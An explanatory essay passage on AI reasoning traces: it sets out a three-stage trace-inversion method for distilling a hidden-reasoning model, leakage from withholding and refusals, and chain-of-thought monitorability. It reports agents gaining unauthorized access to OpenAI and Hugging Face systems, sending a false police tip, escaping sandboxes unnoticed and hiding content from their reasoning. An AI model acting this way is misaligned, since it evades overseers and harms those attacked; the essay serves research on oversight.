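Summaries leave out more of longer traces. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) estimated that GPT-5 mini's traces averaged about 3,200 tokens and its summaries about 690. A summary of that length can still describe the method and the main results, which is a lot of help to someone training a model to reason the same way.

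Zhang and colleagues showed how to turn that information back into something resembling a trace, a technique they call trace inversion. The attacker needs a question, the answer and, if available, the summary. The attack has three stages:

1. Train an inversion model. The attacker takes 10,000 public questions on math, science, coding and logic, along with full traces from an open reasoning model, and has another model shorten each trace into a summary. The inversion model learns to write the full trace from the question, summary and answer.
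2. Query the target. The attacker sends the target model 10,000 different questions, collects its answers and summaries, and has the inversion model write a synthetic trace for each.
3. Train a student. The attacker trains a small model to produce the synthetic traces followed by the target's answers.

The main target was GPT-5 mini, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. MATH500 is a set of competition math problems, and JEEBench covers physics, chemistry and math. The table gives the percentage of questions the student answered correctly:

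| Student's extra training | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries | 56.8 | 11.7 |
| Synthetic traces, inversion model trained on R1 | 77.6 | 42.3 |
| R1's own traces | 79.8 | 44.8 |
| Synthetic traces, inversion model trained on a small version of R1 | 73.2 | 31.6 |
| The small version's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that training a student on synthetic traces works far better than training it on GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries: the scores were 77.6% against 56.8% on MATH500, and 42.3% against 11.7% on JEEBench. But training on the answers and summaries made the student much worse than the original. Training on synthetic traces improved on the original student by 6.4 percentage points on MATH500 and 14.0 on JEEBench.

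The attacker in that experiment also did not need to attack GPT-5 mini. Training the student directly on the traces of DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could obtain, gave slightly better results than training it on the synthetic traces. Zhang and colleagues expect inversion to be more useful when the target is much stronger than any open model the attacker has.

The results with the small version of R1 are a better guide to that situation. There, the synthetic traces clearly beat the small model's own traces, but they improved on the original student by only 2.0 points on MATH500 and 3.3 on JEEBench. These gains are modest, but collecting the 10,000 responses from GPT-5 mini cost only about $70. With an inversion model trained on R1, increasing the number of queries from 5,000 to 15,000 raised the student's MATH500 score from 67.0% to 80.8%.

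### How much the summary adds

To find out how much an attacker gains from summaries, Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack without them. They used R1 as the target and pretended that its traces were hidden. With the inversion model trained on the small version of R1, the student's scores were:

| What the attacker sees | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and summaries | 71.8 | 36.3 |
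| Answers only | 66.4 | 29.7 |

The summaries raised the student's score by 5.4 points on MATH500 and 6.6 on JEEBench. Without them, the attack produced a student that scored lower than the original on MATH500 and only slightly higher on JEEBench.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding summaries does not prevent an attacker from copying a model's reasoning ability. Their strongest evidence is a version of the attack without summaries in which the student reached 77.6% and 44.9%. But they trained the inversion model for that version on traces from R1, which was also the target. A real attacker would not have those traces, and one who did would not need to reconstruct them. When they used the weaker inversion model, hiding the summaries removed most of the benefit.

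### A useful trace need not be the true one

A synthetic trace can be good training material without matching what the model wrote. Zhang and colleagues could compare synthetic traces with real ones for R1, but not for GPT-5 mini, because they did not have its real traces. For R1, with summaries and the weaker inversion model, the synthetic traces scored about 53 out of 100 for word overlap with the real ones. A general-purpose model that was prompted for the task but not trained on it scored 35. Two solutions to the same math problem will share many words anyway, so a score of 53 does not show that the inversion model recovered the same steps.

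Trace inversion is therefore a much greater threat to a provider worried about distillation than to the colleague with the dispute on file. If the summary leaves out the dispute, an inversion model has no information from which to recover it. The model might instead write a convincing paragraph about a family wedding. An invented reason could still hurt the colleague if it were embarrassing and an observer took it for the real trace.

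### Full traces against summaries

OpenAI reported evidence in November 2026 that hiding the exact trace slows copying. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* argues that protecting exact traces matters for cyber safety. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives the details of the experiment.

OpenAI had an Astra-class model do programming and defensive security work. It then trained two copies of the same student model, one on the summaries that users can see and the other on the full traces. Both students then had a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training rewards its correct answers. OpenAI tested them on two benchmarks of cybersecurity skill, one of which, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browser components. These are their scores, in percent, when they could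 use about 520,000 tokens:

| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The student trained on full traces did better on both tests, but only when it had a large token budget for reasoning. With a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, compared with 13.6% for the student trained on full traces. OpenAI has a commercial interest in concluding that traces need protection, although it reported this contrary result.

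Javaheri and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in September. They gave the summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini to a small off-the-shelf model and asked it to expand them into full traces. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they did not train this model for the task. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter student on the expanded text, and afterward used reinforcement learning to train it on math problems. The student ended up about as good as one that had started from the real traces.

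Javaheri and colleagues think the borrowed reasoning only needs to get the student started. The student learns from an expanded summary roughly how to approach problems it could not solve before, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve them reliably. In a test with an open model as the target, the student trained on expanded summaries was behind before reinforcement learning but caught up during it. The researchers infer that any defense that reveals enough to rebuild an approximate trace is probably ineffective, but they still see some value in summaries, which keep out passwords and force the attacker to do extra work.

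In OpenAI's experiment, reinforcement learning did not reliably close the gap. The lead of the student with full traces shrank from 11.8 to 7.8 points on SEC-bench Pro but grew from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench. Several differences between the two studies could explain this. Javaheri and colleagues used only small students and math problems, where a few lines of summary may be enough to reconstruct a solution. A security task can involve hundreds of steps and many failed attempts. OpenAI also gave its student only a little reinforcement learning and, as far as the article reports, did not expand the summaries first.

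OpenAI's result therefore shows that summaries are worse training material than full traces if an attacker uses them as they are. But an attacker capable of running reinforcement learning could easily expand the summaries first, at little extra cost. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI plans further tests with other students and training methods. The most useful addition would be a student trained on expanded summaries of the same security work.

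## Withholding reasoning on every query

When a system withholds its reasoning on every query, an observer can't learn anything about a particular query from the missing reasoning. In the 1,000-query example, all 1,000 traces would be missing, including the 50 on the protected subject, and an observer would still put the chance that any one query is on that subject at 5%. If the provider also returns no summaries, distillers have nothing to expand, and there is no summarizer whose habits could reveal a secret.

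Withholding reasoning on every query is also the easiest simulatable rule to apply, because the provider doesn't have to predict which questions might lead to dangerous reasoning or check that its summaries all look alike.

### What still varies

Hiding the trace does nothing about the other things a user sees. Let S be the secret, D the decision to show or hide the trace, and A everything else in the response, including the answer and any refusal. Leaving aside the text of traces the user gets to read, the leak splits into two parts:

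I(S; A, D) = I(S; A) + I(S; D | A)

The term I(S; A) measures how much the answer alone reveals about S. I(S; D | A) is what the decision adds for someone who has already read the answer. Withholding reasoning on every query makes D constant, which reduces I(S; D | A) to zero but doesn't change I(S; A).

An AI system that withholds its reasoning on every query can still leak the whole secret through its answers. Suppose the purchasing assistant with a confidential price limit never shows its reasoning, but accepts or rejects offers. A supplier can still find the limit by repeated halving, with the same ten questions as before, because each "yes" or "no" reveals which half of the remaining range contains the limit, as the missing trace did before.

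Refusals are just as informative. In Otroshi Shahreza's test, one model was three times as likely to refuse a question about a person's psychiatric diagnosis if the person had one. If 5% of a company's staff have a diagnosis, a refusal raises the probability that the employee in question has one to about 14%, whether or not anyone can read the reasoning. To prevent this, the company would have to make the assistant refuse every such question, as an agency does with a Glomar response.

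The length and timing of a response still vary, and an agent also reveals information through the files it opens and the messages it sends. Anthropic is testing a setting that leaves the reasoning field empty but returns the short progress updates some models write between actions. In Anthropic's example, the model reports that some code never refreshes an expired token and names the file it is editing to fix this. An agent that found something sensitive in a file might mention it in the next update.

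### The unraveling argument

Blanket withholding hides a lot of reasoning that the provider would be happy to show. Economists have a well-known argument that such silence is hard to keep up. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. The sellers may stay silent but can't lie, for instance because buyers can check their claims. Sellers with good news therefore disclose it, and buyers read silence as bad news.

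For example, suppose five companies sell AI models, and each knows how customers would rate its model's reasoning out of 100 if they could read it. The ratings are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Customers know these five numbers but not which company has which, so they rate every company that withholds its model's reasoning at the average.

| Ratings of the silent companies | Average | Who gains most by publishing |
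|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | The company with 90 |
| 70, 50, 30, 10 | 40 | The company with 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | The company with 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | The company with 30 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

Each company that publishes lowers the average among those that haven't, until even the company with 30 has a reason to publish. Customers then correctly assume that the only company still silent is the worst.

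The same thing can happen inside one office. Suppose the company with the office assistant hides all reasoning about staff, but lets each of its 100 employees waive the rule for their own file. Five have something sensitive in their files and decline. Eighty of the other 95 waive the rule because they have nothing to hide, and 15 decline on principle. A worker who finds the reasoning about a colleague hidden can then estimate a 5 in 20, or 25%, chance that the colleague's file contains something sensitive. If ten of the 15 waive the rule to avoid suspicion, the chance rises to 50%.

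### Why a fixed rule stops it

Unraveling requires someone who knows what the hidden material contains and can choose to reveal it. A provider that withholds reasoning on every query makes that choice before the model has written anything, and still withholds a trace that turns out to be harmless or even flattering. Observers therefore can't tell harmless traces from the rest.

The rule is hard to keep when an exception would help the provider. Suppose users accuse a model of bias on ten occasions. If the provider publishes the hidden reasoning to show that the first nine accusations are wrong, then stays silent on the tenth, most people will conclude that the tenth was true.

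Providers sometimes publish selected traces. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) mentions an OpenAI report on a case of misaligned agent activity that included excerpts from the agents' reasoning alongside plain-language interpretations. Those excerpts were unflattering, and outsiders learned something from them. But if a provider published excerpts only when they supported its own account, the public would learn to infer from missing excerpts that the reasoning did not support that account. The provider could avoid this by announcing in advance which kinds of incident will lead to publication.

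A fixed rule also can't stop unraveling between companies, because each company chooses whether to adopt the rule, knowing roughly what its traces look like. If four rivals publish their traces, customers may wonder what the fifth is hiding. They may draw conclusions about its model as a whole, but they still learn nothing about any particular query, so the colleague with the dispute on file is no worse off.

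### When unraveling fails

None of the three large American providers returns raw traces, so unraveling has not happened among them. The unraveling argument depends on several assumptions, most of which are doubtful for reasoning traces.

One assumption is that publishing costs nothing. Suppose it costs each of the five companies the equivalent of 25 points, because competitors copy the model. The companies rated 90 and 70 still gain by publishing, but the one rated 50 would end up with 25 if it published and 30 if it stayed silent. Unraveling stops there, with three companies silent. At a cost of 55 points, even the best company would stay silent.

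Competitors can train their own models on a model's reasoning traces, which is called distillation. A developer that has already released its model for anyone to download has much less to lose this way by showing the traces. So when such a developer shows its traces and a closed rival doesn't, the difference is only weak evidence that the rival has something to hide.

Unraveling also stops early if some companies have no choice. Suppose there are two companies at each rating, and a contract forbids one company in each pair from publishing. Of the five that can publish, those rated 90, 70 and 50 do. Those rated 30 and 10 do better by staying silent, because a silent company is then worth about 41 points, the average of all seven silent companies, instead of 10.

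Disclosure must also be credible. A user usually can't check that a trace from a closed model is the text the model wrote, and the provider could edit it before showing it. Even a genuine trace may misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Davies and Bearman describe models that write a plausible justification for an answer they had already chosen.

Finally, customers have to notice that the reasoning is being withheld and agree on what reasoning would count as favorable. Many chatbot users have never seen another model's reasoning. A security firm might prefer traces that record every doubt, while an online retailer might find them alarming.

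Davies and Bearman's audit of what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind report about their own traces is a partial test. They looked for five indicators of how well people can use traces to oversee a model. No company reported all five, but each was reported by at least one. By the unraveling argument, readers should assume the missing results are bad. But the companies use different tests, so readers can't easily rank them, and a missing result may only mean that nobody ran the test.

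### What users and researchers lose

Suppose an agent matches a company's invoices to its payments and wrongly assumes that two suppliers with similar names are the same firm. An accountant who reads the reasoning can catch the assumption before the agent pays anyone. If the accountant sees only a report that 214 invoices match, no one may notice the mistake until a supplier complains.

O'Shei warns that developers who see less of an agent's reasoning may have to clean up after a destructive action they could have prevented. This is a developer's judgment, not a measurement, but it fits how agents work, since a bad plan normally comes before a bad action.

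Showing thin summaries leaves much of this problem unsolved. When the user in *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries* set a puzzle about finding a fake coin, Codex returned headings such as "Designing 12-coin weighing strategy", while the paid API's summary included a note about wording the instructions so that nobody could confuse the two sides of the scale. Headings show that an agent is working on the right task but give little sign of whether it is doing the task well, and withholding reasoning on every query removes the headings too.

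Outside researchers lose evidence as well. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, classifies monitoring by OpenAI's customers as structurally limited because customers can see summaries but not raw traces. Davies and Bearman note that four of their five indicators are measured on the traces themselves, including how readable the traces are and how often a monitor catches harmful behavior. Without the traces, nobody outside the company can reproduce its results.

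### What traces are worth for oversight now

The more overseers can learn from a trace, the more they lose when it is withheld. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), a paper endorsed by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, described reading traces as a promising way to oversee AI but warned that it might be fragile. Events in 2026 supported both parts of that view.

That summer, OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorized access to systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI later said its trace-monitoring system would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. This is OpenAI's own assessment, but it suggests that the traces contained clear signs of what the agents were doing.

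The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, published less encouraging results in December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures from their tests:

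- **Reasoning without writing it down.** GPT-6 Astra solved math problems without any written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems of about six minutes.
- **Leaving things out on request.** Recent models were better at keeping a specified subject out of their reasoning, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The researchers told the models to do it, so the test doesn't show how often models do it unprompted.
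- **Escaping a sandbox.** Models tried to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

The sandbox result came from a pre-release model without its safeguards. The model refused to try to escape in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complex actions. But when reasoning is withheld on every query, customers are in much the same position as that monitor, because they can see what an agent does but not its reasoning.

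Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion about the trend a few weeks earlier, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They studied two abilities that make a model's traces less useful: how much it can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning shows. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some changes to their internal design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over the trace. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

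The trend will be hard to reverse, because predicting text well is a large part of what makes a model capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond monitoring traces.

If traces keep losing value, hiding them will do less harm to oversight. But that doesn't mean the harm is already small. AISI still considers monitoring useful, and a math problem is much shorter than the multiday operation against Hugging Face. Hiding traces also makes the decline harder to follow, because outsiders who never see a model's reasoning can't tell whether it has become less informative.

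### Who reads the hidden traces

Providers reply that they already monitor the reasoning they hide from users, and OpenAI gave its ability to do so as a reason for hiding traces. A provider is well placed to monitor because it sees the full text from every customer and can use unreleased models as monitors. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents pursued a second task alongside their assigned one while another model reviewed their actions. How often the reviewer noticed the second task depended on how strong it was relative to the agent.

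Critics answer that the monitor has to be switched on, and it was off during the Hugging Face incident. Davies and Bearman add that red-teaming exercises, in which testers look for ways around a defense, have found gaps in what monitors cover. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, list other incidents from the same year: Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies. O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI companies must not make their systems more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize them.

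A provider that monitors reasoning also doesn't know what each customer wants. A system that searches for cyber attacks may not flag an agent that decides to skip a manager's approval for a small purchase, but the customer might have fired an employee for doing the same. And a provider that finds something embarrassing in a trace has a reason not to disclose it.

The providers' reply is a good argument that traces hidden from users can still be read. But it gives outsiders no way to check how carefully anyone reads them, so most of the compromises involve showing the traces to someone else.

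### Raw traces for vetted outsiders

Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give raw traces to qualified third parties, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the company. They would limit access to these parties because they accept that traces can help competitors and may contain dangerous information. Several developers have given METR raw traces from their internal models for its frontier risk report, and Google DeepMind has said it may grant such access when it is proportionate to a specific purpose.

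This exception doesn't restore the leak for ordinary users, as long as access depends on who requests it and not on what a trace contains. A worker whose assistant never shows its reasoning learns nothing about a colleague from knowing that a researcher can read traces. The leak would return if the reviewer gave verdicts on individual queries, as in an appeal against a decision to withhold.

The leak could also return if the provider chose which traces to hand over. A reviewer who receives 900 of 1,000 requested traces has reason to suspect the other 100. The provider could prevent this by letting the reviewer draw a random sample or send test questions that involve only invented files. The test questions would also keep real users' secrets from the reviewer.

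The remaining risk is that a reviewer leaks the text. If 20 reviewers each independently had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. A provider can reduce the damage by letting reviewers read traces only on its own computers.

If some providers open their traces to reviewers and others refuse, unraveling may begin again between companies. Here it would be useful, because it would pressure the companies with the most to hide without exposing any user's secrets. But the pressure might not be enough. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than its earlier models, drew heavy criticism for it and released the model anyway.

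### Delayed release

A provider could instead publish all its traces after a fixed delay, such as one year. Competitors would gain less from them by then, because newer models would be better than the one that produced them. Researchers would get their evidence, but too late to stop an agent that was misbehaving when it produced the traces.

The delay reveals nothing if it is the same for every trace and the provider then publishes all of them. But some traces will still be sensitive after a year, such as those containing a personnel file or instructions for making a poison. If the provider reviews the traces before releasing them and holds some back, it has only postponed selective withholding. In the earlier example with 10,000 queries, it would publish 9,840 traces, and anyone who could match them to the queries would know which 160 were dangerous.

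Publishing traces from a standard set of test questions would be safer. The provider would choose the questions in advance, use only invented personal data, leave out subjects such as poisons, and publish every trace on a date it had already announced. None of these decisions would depend on what the model wrote. But a model might behave differently on test questions than in ordinary use.

### Models that show everything

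Full disclosure also avoids the problem, because a system that always shows its reasoning makes no choice about withholding that an observer could interpret. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come close to this because whoever runs one can read its traces. However, *What Is Reasoning*, a programmer's blog post from August 2026, warns that the traces can be long and confusing.

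Showing the reasoning on every query can reveal private information directly. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, some models repeated private records in their reasoning but not in their answers. A user who can read that reasoning no longer has to infer what the records contain, which is worse for the person concerned than if the reasoning were withheld and the user only became suspicious. Full disclosure therefore suits tasks where the model has no secrets to repeat, such as solving a math problem or explaining a published article.

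A company that gives an open-weight model access to private files will probably want to hide some of the reasoning from its staff. It then has to choose its own withholding rule, and if it hides only the sensitive traces, the fact that a trace is hidden again leaks information about it. The original developer also can't watch for misuse, because the model runs on someone else's computers.

Open-weight models can partly substitute for access to closed ones, because researchers can read every trace, change the model and repeat the experiment. But their findings may not hold for a stronger closed model. The jump from six minutes to 40 in AISI's math test shows how quickly a new model can make findings about older ones out of date.
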